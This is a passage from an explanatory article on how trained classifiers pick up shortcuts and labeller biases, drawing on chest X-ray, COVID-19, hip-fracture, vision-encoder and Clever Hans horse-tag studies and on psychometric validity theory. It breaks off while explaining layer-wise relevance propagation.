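# Detecting unintended and labeller-dependent features in trained classifiers

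## What a classifier can learn instead of its target

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia, online comments by whether they are offensive, or statements by whether they are true. Programmers usually build one by gathering examples, labelling each with a category, and running a learning procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. The resulting rule may not be the one they wanted, because it may depend on something that merely accompanies the right answer or reproduce mistakes in the labels. In either case, the classifier can still score high on the standard test. The methods for finding these faults come partly from machine learning and partly from psychology, where researchers had the same problem with their own tests decades earlier.

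### Training and testing

In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace the basic procedure for training classifiers to the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It used photosensors to read an image as a grid of 20 by 20 pixels. It then multiplied each pixel's value by a coefficient, added the results, and assigned the image to one of two classes depending on whether the total was positive or negative. After each wrong answer, it adjusted the coefficients slightly. Today's neural networks have many layers and far more coefficients, but their training method descends from this one.

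The training procedure receives only the inputs and their labels. If someone had mislabelled the training images, the Perceptron would have adjusted its coefficients towards the wrong classes in the same way.

To check the result, developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and hold the other back as a test set. A rule that has only memorised the training examples does badly on the held-out ones. But because the split is random, the two parts differ only in which examples they contain. A good score therefore shows only that the rule works on more inputs of the same kind, with labels from the same source.

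Four things are easy to confuse. The *target concept* is what the developers want the classifier to recognise, such as pneumonia or offensiveness. The *label* is the category attached to an example. The *labeller* is the person, institutional record or other model that supplied the label. The *function learned* is the rule that the trained classifier computes. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, write Y\* for the ideal label, Ỹ for the label in the data and Ŷ for the classifier's output. The standard test compares Ŷ with Ỹ, but the developers want to know how Ŷ compares with Y\*.

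### Shortcuts

A classifier trained on perfectly labelled data can still learn something other than its target. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), demonstrates this with a toy task. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two classes: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned position. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

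Position is an *unintended feature* here, a property of the input that affects the output but should not matter to the target concept. More exactly, it is a *shortcut*, an unintended feature that predicts the correct answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. A *spurious correlation* makes a shortcut possible by statistically linking a label in the data to a feature irrelevant to the target concept. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a classifier that relies on grass to predict "cow" can fail when the cow is on a beach. In a well-known case, pneumonia classifiers learned to detect a metal token that marked which hospital had taken the X-ray.

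Geirhos and colleagues point out that even large and varied datasets contain systematic links of this kind, so making a dataset larger doesn't solve the problem. An *external test*, on data from a different source, helps because the link may be absent there, which would expose the classifier's errors. But the new data may also contain the link. If a second laboratory happened to place its stars and moons in the same corners, the position rule would pass again.

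### Labels that are off target

A shortcut correlates with correct labels, whereas a *label-dependent concept* arises when the labels contain systematic errors and the classifier learns them too.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways for this to come about. There may be a gap between the concept and what the records contain, as when medical costs stand in for medical need. The instrument may err more for some people than for others: pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Or people supply the labels and bring their own habits to the work. Some words that outsiders use as slurs have a different meaning among speakers of African American English, and labellers who do not know the dialect may mark a harmless post as offensive. For all three Li and colleagues use the term *label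 bias*, and they define it by comparing groups. Labels are biased if the chance that they are correct is different inside some group *g* than outside it:

P(Y\* = Ỹ | G = g) ≠ P(Y\* = Ỹ | G ≠ g)

Random labelling errors are a milder problem than consistent ones. A classifier can learn to flag a harmless word if a labeller always marks comments that contain it, but it has no pattern in the text to learn when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button on one comment in fifty.

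Reliance on an unintended feature can be hard to distinguish from reliance on a labeller-dependent one. Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. Geirhos and colleagues classify this as shortcut learning. But the tool had learned from past human decisions, and if those decisions favoured men, gender helped to predict the labels in the cases where the labels were wrong. Using gender would then also have improved the tool's measured accuracy on a held-out set of past decisions.

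### An example with numbers

Suppose a website has 1,000 comments, of which 200 are in a dialect, D. One comment in ten is truly offensive, both in D and outside it. The labellers mark all of these as offensive, but they also mark 20 harmless comments in D, because these contain an expression that sounds like an insult to people who do not speak D.

| | Dialect D | Other comments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
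| Comments | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Truly offensive | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Labelled offensive | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Harmless but labelled offensive | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A classifier that reproduces the labellers' habit scores 100% against the labels on the 1,000 comments, but it is right about only 980 of them, or 98%. Its 20 errors are all false alarms on harmless comments in D. It wrongly flags 11% of the 180 harmless comments in D and none of the other 720 harmless comments.

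A classifier that is always right disagrees with the labels on 20 comments, so it scores 98%. A developer who picks the model with the best test score therefore picks a less accurate one.

Scoring each group separately, the usual precaution against unfairness, makes the evaluation more misleading. Measured against the labels, the copying classifier scores 100% in both groups and appears perfectly fair. The classifier that is always right scores 100% outside D but only 90% within it, so an auditor would report that it fails speakers of D. More data of the same kind doesn't help. With 100,000 comments from the same labellers, every percentage stays the same and the developer only becomes more confident in it. An external test also fails if it uses comments from a different website but the same labellers, or new labellers with the same habit. A label-dependent concept is therefore harder to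 find than a shortcut, because it takes a better source of labels, while new inputs are enough to expose a shortcut.

### How faulty labels distort real tests

Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. They used 1,471 Twitter posts, each with labels from about ten crowd workers and a reference label from an earlier project that had told its workers to judge posts in context. As a deliberate worst case, they kept only the label for each post from the worker with the largest bias against African American English. They then trained classifiers on a growing number of these labels and scored them against both the biased labels and the reference labels. Against the biased labels, the classifier seemed to be more accurate on African American English than on other posts, and the gap closed as the data grew. Against the reference labels, it was less accurate on African American English,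 and the gap widened. The reference labels were also majority votes of crowd workers, so they are a better standard than the biased labels but not a perfect one.

In medical imaging, the labeller is sometimes a machine. In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or tumour, and a score between 0 and 1 measures the overlap with a reference outline. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tested a breast-tumour model against outlines by radiologists and against automatic ones. The gap in scores between age groups was 0.040 on the radiologists' outlines and 0.056 on the automatic ones, 40% larger. When they trained a model on the automatic outlines, the gap measured against the radiologists' outlines grew to 0.066. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found a different distortion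 in images of the neck. Their model's outlines scored about 0.97 against those of a related model but only about 0.89 against the experts'. The two models had partly learned from the same expert labels. Using the related model's outlines as the reference instead of the experts' made the age gap smaller but statistically significant, because it removed most of the random variation.

So faulty labels can reverse, inflate or shrink a gap, and there is no standard correction. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that popular fairness measures still assume the test labels are correct, and that researchers often acknowledge the labels may be biased but rarely measure by how much.

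Label bias can be detected to some extent without better labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) divided their data into five parts, trained on four at a time, and had the model predict the fifth. They counted a suspected error wherever the model's confident prediction differed from the given label. To test this, they took photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for some of the women. The rate of suspected errors for women was 3.1% with no outlines altered, 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. When all the women's outlines were altered, the signal weakened because the model had learned the shrunken outlines as normal. The ordinary test, which measures the gap between men and women using the given labels, did worse. As the altered share rose from 50% to 75%, the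 measured gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

This kind of audit works only if the labellers are inconsistent. If the labellers in the dialect example mark the expression every time it occurs, the model's predictions match their labels and the audit flags nothing.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

In the example, 20% of the comments in D are labelled "offensive", compared with 10% of the rest. We can compute this correlation before training a classifier, but it does not show which features a classifier trained on the data will use. The star and moon pictures contained three features that correlated with the answer, and the network used only one of them.

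*Reliance* is a property of the model. A model relies on a feature if its output changes when that feature changes and everything else relevant stays the same. Establishing this requires an intervention, often with a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ in one feature and as far as possible in nothing else. For example, two classifiers might both reproduce the faulty labels, one by flagging the misunderstood expression wherever it occurs and the other by flagging it only when the spelling and grammar are those of D. Their scores are identical, including the 11% false alarms. If a harmless comment is rewritten in standard spelling and grammar with the expression left in, only the second classifier's output changes, which shows that only the second relies on dialect as such. Both classifiers harm the people who speak the dialect.

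The converse mistake, inferring reliance on dialect from a difference in outputs between groups, is also common. If comments in D were offensive twice as often, a classifier that was always right would flag them twice as often without relying on dialect. A difference in outputs is a reason to look for reliance, but it doesn't establish it.

Interventions of this sort are much older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story they heard by word of mouth about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. Rats see colour poorly, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

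An experiment can show that a model relies on a feature, but not whether it should. The statistical definition of a spurious correlation as one that is not causal does not settle this, because a non-causal correlation can be stable and useful for prediction. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so the height of the tide predicts how bright the night will be, although raising the tide would not brighten the night. Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that applied a causal definition. Researchers objected to a feature because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on new data, because a human would not use it, or because its use did harm. A feature can be acceptable on one of these grounds and objectionable on another. For example,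 dialect might keep predicting the labels at every website with similar labellers, and so hold on new data, while its use did harm at each of them.

Formal definitions of spurious correlation tend to assume that we already know which attributes are spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from a set of "spurious attributes" and defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class and one of them. Someone has to decide what goes into the set, which takes a little knowledge of radiology for the metal token and a speaker of D for the expression in D. Li and colleagues make the same point about label bias, which "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone" because it exists only relative to a concept that someone has chosen.

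### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality, qualities nobody can observe directly. They usually checked a test by correlating it with a *criterion*, an outside measure that served the same role as a classifier's labels. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what to do when the criterion is no better than the test. They imagine comparing a test for "compulsive rigidity" with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If the patient's test score doesn't match the rating, the mismatch alone doesn't show which is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating no single measure as final and asking whether the scores behave, across many kinds of evidence, as the theory of the concept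 predicts. This is a way to assess *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that agreement between two measurements is evidence of validity when the methods are very different, but shows only reliability when they are very similar. They also held that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests meant to measure something else. For example, three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general mental-alertness test that had the same format, so the three parts hardly measured a separate social ability.

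Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, included the effects of using a test in his account of validity. He called the influence of an unintended feature on scores "construct-irrelevant variance", and acknowledged that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of broader mathematical ability. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems. The definitions below largely follow theirs.

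| Property | Definition | In the dialect example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeated measurements of an unchanged thing give the same result. | The copying classifier gives the same output every time, so it is fully reliable. |
| Content validity | The measure covers every relevant part of the concept and nothing else. | A misunderstood expression counts towards offensiveness. |
| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other measures of the same concept that have already proved sound. | Speakers of D would disagree with the classifier on 20 comments. |
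| Discriminant validity | Scores follow measures of other concepts only as far as the concepts are related. | The classifier flags 20% of D and 10% of the rest, though the true rates are equal. |
| Predictive validity | Scores predict things that should go with the concept and that played no part in building the measure. | Flagged comments should draw more complaints from the people who receive them. |
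| Consequential validity | The effects of using the scores are acceptable. | Speakers of D lose harmless comments. |

Predictive and convergent validity are easy to misapply to classifiers. A high score on held-out labels does not establish predictive validity, because those labels come from the same source as the training labels. Agreement with another measure counts as convergent validity only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can otherwise give a false sense of security. Agreement with a second classifier trained on the same labels would have this problem.

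Cronbach and Meehl thought a test could still be useful if its criterion was faulty. The thermometer is an example. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, which served as the label. They came to prefer the thermometer because different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same mark, and a theory of heat eventually explained why. Similarly, a classifier that disagrees with its labels on 20 comments may be right where the labels are wrong, but showing this requires evidence from outside the labels.

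## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network trained on one hospital's X-rays still works at another hospital. They believed they were the first to do so. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained one pneumonia classifier on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for an external test.

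They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

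The two single-hospital classifiers did worse at each other's hospital than at their own. They also scored a little lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to rule out chance.

The classifier trained on both hospitals' images did about as well at each hospital as the classifier trained there alone. It clearly beat the other classifiers, scoring 0.931, only when the researchers pooled the test images and ranked both hospitals' patients in a single list.

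### Why the hospital predicts the disease

According to the labels, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. Suppose an X-ray contains a faint shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five, starting from the odds at that hospital:

odds after seeing the shadow = odds at the hospital × 5

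At Mount Sinai the starting odds are 34.2 to 65.8, or 0.52. The shadow raises them to 2.6, a probability of 72%. At NIH the starting odds are 0.012, and the same shadow raises them to 0.06, a probability of about 6%. So a classifier that tells the hospitals apart and scores the shadow far higher at Mount Sinai makes smaller errors on the pooled training data than one that uses only the lungs. Training reduces these errors, so it pushes the classifier to use differences between the hospitals.

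Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence the output, highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The well-known story about the token comes from these heatmaps, but they were made with the network that identified hospitals, and the study did not test whether the pneumonia classifiers used the token too. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

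The hospital alone predicts pneumonia well in this dataset. Of the X-rays from the two hospitals, 91% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Consider a rule that always ranks Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, there is a 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73 probability that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, in which case the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25% of draws, both come from the same hospital, and guessing at random ranks half of those pairs correctly. This gives an expected AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried the rule on their test images and got an AUC of 0.861 without using any image content.

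Recognising the hospital doesn't help a classifier when all the patients come from one hospital, because they all have the same starting odds of disease. It doesn't help in Indiana either, where an image that resembles Mount Sinai's gets a higher score for no medical reason.

To test this explanation, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The second column below is calculated from the rates in the same way as above.

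| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Classifier's AUC on both pooled | Classifier's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled score rose as the imbalance grew in either direction, which is strong evidence that the classifiers used the hospital to make their predictions. The decline in Indiana is weaker evidence, because it is based on the same 39 cases and the uncertainty ranges around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

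Mount Sinai's higher pneumonia rate came partly from its patients and partly from its labels. Its patients were sicker, and many were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled its reports also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A classifier that used signs of the hospital to predict pneumonia could therefore learn the effect of this labelling rule.

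Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient department and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

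### COVID-19 detectors with one source for each class

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. The disease rate was 100% in one source and 0% in the other, so a classifier could label every image correctly by recognising its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. They used 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For an external test they used X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

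The detectors lost half of their performance on the Spanish images. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

The fall might have occurred because disease was harder to see in the Spanish images. Images chosen for scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish dataset counted patients as positive based on a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish data, counting as positive only images on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they switched to simpler networks.

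The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left/right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the changed images to the opposite class, so the changes included most of what the detectors used. But because the generators made these changes together, the test did not show which ones mattered.

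To test features separately, the researchers edited images by hand. When they swapped the left/right markers between one COVID-19-positive and one negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700 times. As a control, they moved 1,000 random patches of the same size, and in each experiment at most four of these had a larger effect. The predictions therefore depended on the markers and shoulder position, at least for the edited images.

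DeGrave and colleagues also doubted that the half of the performance that remained in Spain all came from signs of the disease. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and positioning differed between positive and negative patients in a similar way in both. A detector could therefore use these shortcuts at the new hospitals and still score well. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. That inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from the shared shortcuts.

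In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. This avoids the worst case, in which the hospital alone determines the label, but it isn't enough. NIH and Mount Sinai had each supplied both, and the difference in their rates of positive cases still made the hospital useful for predicting the label.

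### Hip fractures in matched patients

For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also collected five facts about each patient and fourteen about how the hospital had handled the case. From the image alone, their models predicted all of these, as well as fracture, better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner used, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. A model given only the facts about handling, not the image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

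The researchers then changed the test set but not the classifier. They kept all 207 test images with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures. When they chose these at random, the AUC was 0.77. When they chose patients of similar age and the same sex, it was 0.76, so an audit that matched only on age and sex would have missed the problem. When they also matched on weight for height, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as scanner and department, reduced it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

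This classifier was unusually vulnerable to the problem because the researchers had reduced each image to ten numbers before training. For eight of the ten, the scanner explained the differences between images better than any other variable, so the classifier received a lot of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about the bone. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a fracture detector built by Gale and others in Australia, which used a sharp, cropped image of the hip joint. It scored 0.99 on both a random test set and a matched one, although the Australian records contained fewer variables to match on.

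Whether it is wrong for a classifier to use such variables depends on who reads its output. If a doctor already knows that the patient has had a fall, and the classifier has inferred the same fall from the image, the doctor counts that evidence twice by adding the classifier's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together, which is a small loss but one the doctor has no way of seeing.

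### What a pass and a fail show

These studies used three tests that work for other classifiers too.

| Test | If the classifier fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| External test: score it on data from another source | Something that differs between the sources affects the score. It may be a shortcut, the patients or the labels. | The score does not depend on anything peculiar to the training source. It may depend on a shortcut that both sources share. |
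| Confounder prediction: try to predict the suspected feature from the input or from the classifier's activations | The information is there for the classifier to use. It may not use it. | The classifier probably cannot use the feature, unless a better predictor would have found it. |
| Matched test set: make the suspected features equally common among positive and negative cases | Part of the score came from the matched features or from something that goes with them. | The matched features do not explain the score. Unrecorded ones still could. |

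An external score can fall without any change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution, collected over different periods, and got AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67. The score can also fall if the new patients are less ill, because the disease is then harder to see. It can rise too, for instance when a doctor has picked clear cases for the new test set. An external test is most useful when the researchers also rule out other causes, as DeGrave and colleagues did by relabelling the Spanish images.

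Some shortcuts can pass external tests because they come from medical practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube would do well at any hospital where many patients had already been treated, but would miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

Confounder prediction takes the least work of the three and is the easiest to over-interpret. A researcher can run it on the images or on the classifier's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A small classifier trained on activations is called a *probe*. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that a model's diagnoses may not depend on the hospital even if a probe can predict the hospital from the model's activations. The review describes an experiment by Zhang on a model for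 tissue slides. After Zhang filtered the model's activations, the AUC for predicting the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the hospital information was therefore unnecessary for the diagnosis, though a classifier trained on the unfiltered activations might still have used it.

Researchers can also look for confounders before they train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that detect only an image's sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This is a reason not to train on COVIDx, though it does not show that any classifier relies on sharpness or contrast.

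Matching comes closest to measuring how much of a score the suspected features explain. Its simplest form is to score each hospital separately, which reduced Zech and colleagues' score from 0.931 to 0.733 and 0.805. But if doctors send their most serious cases to one scanner, matching on the scanner also removes real differences in how ill the patients are, so even a sound classifier may score lower.

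### Camera traces in general-purpose models

Many developers now build image classifiers on top of a *vision encoder*, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images and that turns any picture into a list of numbers. The developers then train a small classifier on these numbers. Ramos and others showed in 2025 that vision encoders carry traces of the camera and of how a file was compressed. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues explained why.

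The cause resembles the difference in pneumonia rates. Photographers use longer lenses for football pictures than for pictures of building plots, so the lens predicts the subject. To test whether such links matter, the researchers took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and assigned each category one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They then trained networks on versions of the collection in which a growing share of the images was compressed with their category's setting. As the share grew, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way and fell on ordinary test images. Probes also became more accurate at identifying the compression, as well as how the image had been resized and the make of the camera, neither of which the researchers had linked to the categories.

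Stojnić and colleagues separately measured reliance on image compression. They classified each test image by finding the most similar images in a reference set. In one run, reference images in the correct category had the same compression as the test image, and all other reference images had a different compression. In another run, only the reference images in the wrong categories shared the test image's compression. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both runs, so the difference in accuracy measures its influence.

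They ran a similar comparison with real cameras, using encoders trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from the web. The stronger the link between camera settings and subject in the training set, the more the camera interfered with recognising the subject. The probe results on the same encoders were inconclusive, so a researcher who had used only probes would have missed the effect.

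How well a probe detects compression also depends on its layer. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, probes detected compression best in the middle layers and less well in later ones, which suggests that the network picks up the trace and then discards most of it. In a network trained with a strong artificial link, the probes kept improving up to the last layer.

Blurring images, varying their colours and turning some of them grey during training made the encoders less sensitive to both camera and compression traces. Adding a layer to a finished encoder and training that layer to hide the compression settings also reduced both sensitivities, and the encoders still recognised subjects as well as before.

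### Large medical models

Large models trained on medical images still have the problem, to very different degrees. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten models for tissue slides, which look different between laboratories because the staining varies. It used 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier given the output of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

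De Jong and colleagues then examined the errors. Their classifier gave each patch the cancer type of the most similar other patches, so they could see which patches had caused each error. If the centre played no part, about a fifth of these would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is much stronger evidence of reliance on the centre than the 99.3%, because it connects the centre to the classifier's mistakes. Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models in which a patch's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type more often than its centre.

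The evidence on chest X-rays is less direct. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each placed close together. Agreement between models depended more on the source of the images and the angle of view than on the medical findings. This result concerns how the models arrange images, and a classifier built on top of them might still pick out the findings. *RoentMod* (2025) edited real chest X-rays, and its results indicated that leading models trained to diagnose several conditions at once may use shortcuts.

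Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the chest-tube shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They trained probes to detect a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.839 over all patients, 0.840 among patients with a tube and 0.812 among patients without. The presence of a tube can't separate the sick from the healthy within either group, so these scores suggest that it contributed little. However, the probes' confidence rose in the late layers, as earlier researchers had seen in networks with an artificial shortcut confined to one spot in the image. The tube labels were too poor to settle the question. Three of the five images that the researchers inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

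Auditors of a large model often don't know what it was trained on, so they can mistake a correlation in their own test data for a shortcut in the model. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, imagine a sound model that ignores hospital markers. An auditor tests it at a hospital where the marker and pneumonia go together, finds that the model's output correlates with the marker, and wrongly reports a shortcut. The researchers reproduced this problem with artificial images, using models trained on a correlation that was reversed in the audit data. A method that only correlated image features with outputs correctly identified whether a feature raised or lowered the output 18% of the time. Their own method, which finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to a feature and calculates how the output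 would change along it, was right 92% of the time, though in an earlier trial it had failed for features that concern position within the image.

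## Image classifiers that read tags: what explanation methods find and miss

In the X-ray studies, researchers usually suspected a particular feature, such as the scanner, and designed a test for it. Researchers developed explanation methods to find out what a trained classifier relies on, including features nobody had thought of. The most common kind produces a heatmap, and its best-known success is the discovery that a classifier recognised some horses by a copyright notice.

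### Horses with a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 categories of object. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One classifier was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes small patches of a picture, compares them with 256 typical patches and adds up the evidence for each category. It does this for the whole picture and for parts of it, such as each quarter, so it can give extra weight to something that always appears in the same corner.

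The test scores did not reveal the problem with horses, and a developer who looked only at them would have worried about sheep instead. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already compared the Fisher vector classifier and the network by average precision, which is 100% when a classifier ranks every picture of an object above all the pictures without it. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% on horses and 49.58% on sheep, while the network scored 81.60% and 74.04%.

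For horse pictures, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the pictures had a copyright tag from a website of horse photographs. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These counterfactual pairs establish that the classifier relied on the tag in the pictures tested. The researchers gave individual examples and did not report how often the effect occurred across the collection.

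The tag was only one of the classifier's shortcuts. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding competitions, and in those it used the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and when the researchers tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it labelled the picture "aeroplane". They suggest that the network avoided these mistakes because it had already learned from ImageNet what many animals and objects look like, including zebras and a type of horse.

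### From the output back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's score for a category and divides that score among the pixels, working backwards one layer at a time. Each unit in a network adds up contributions from the units below it. The method gives each of those lower units a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution:

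R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (z<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>kj</sub>) × R<sub>j</sub>

Here R<sub>j</sub> is the relevance of unit *j* in the upper layer, and z<sub>ij</sub> is what unit *i* in the lower layer contributed to unit *j*.

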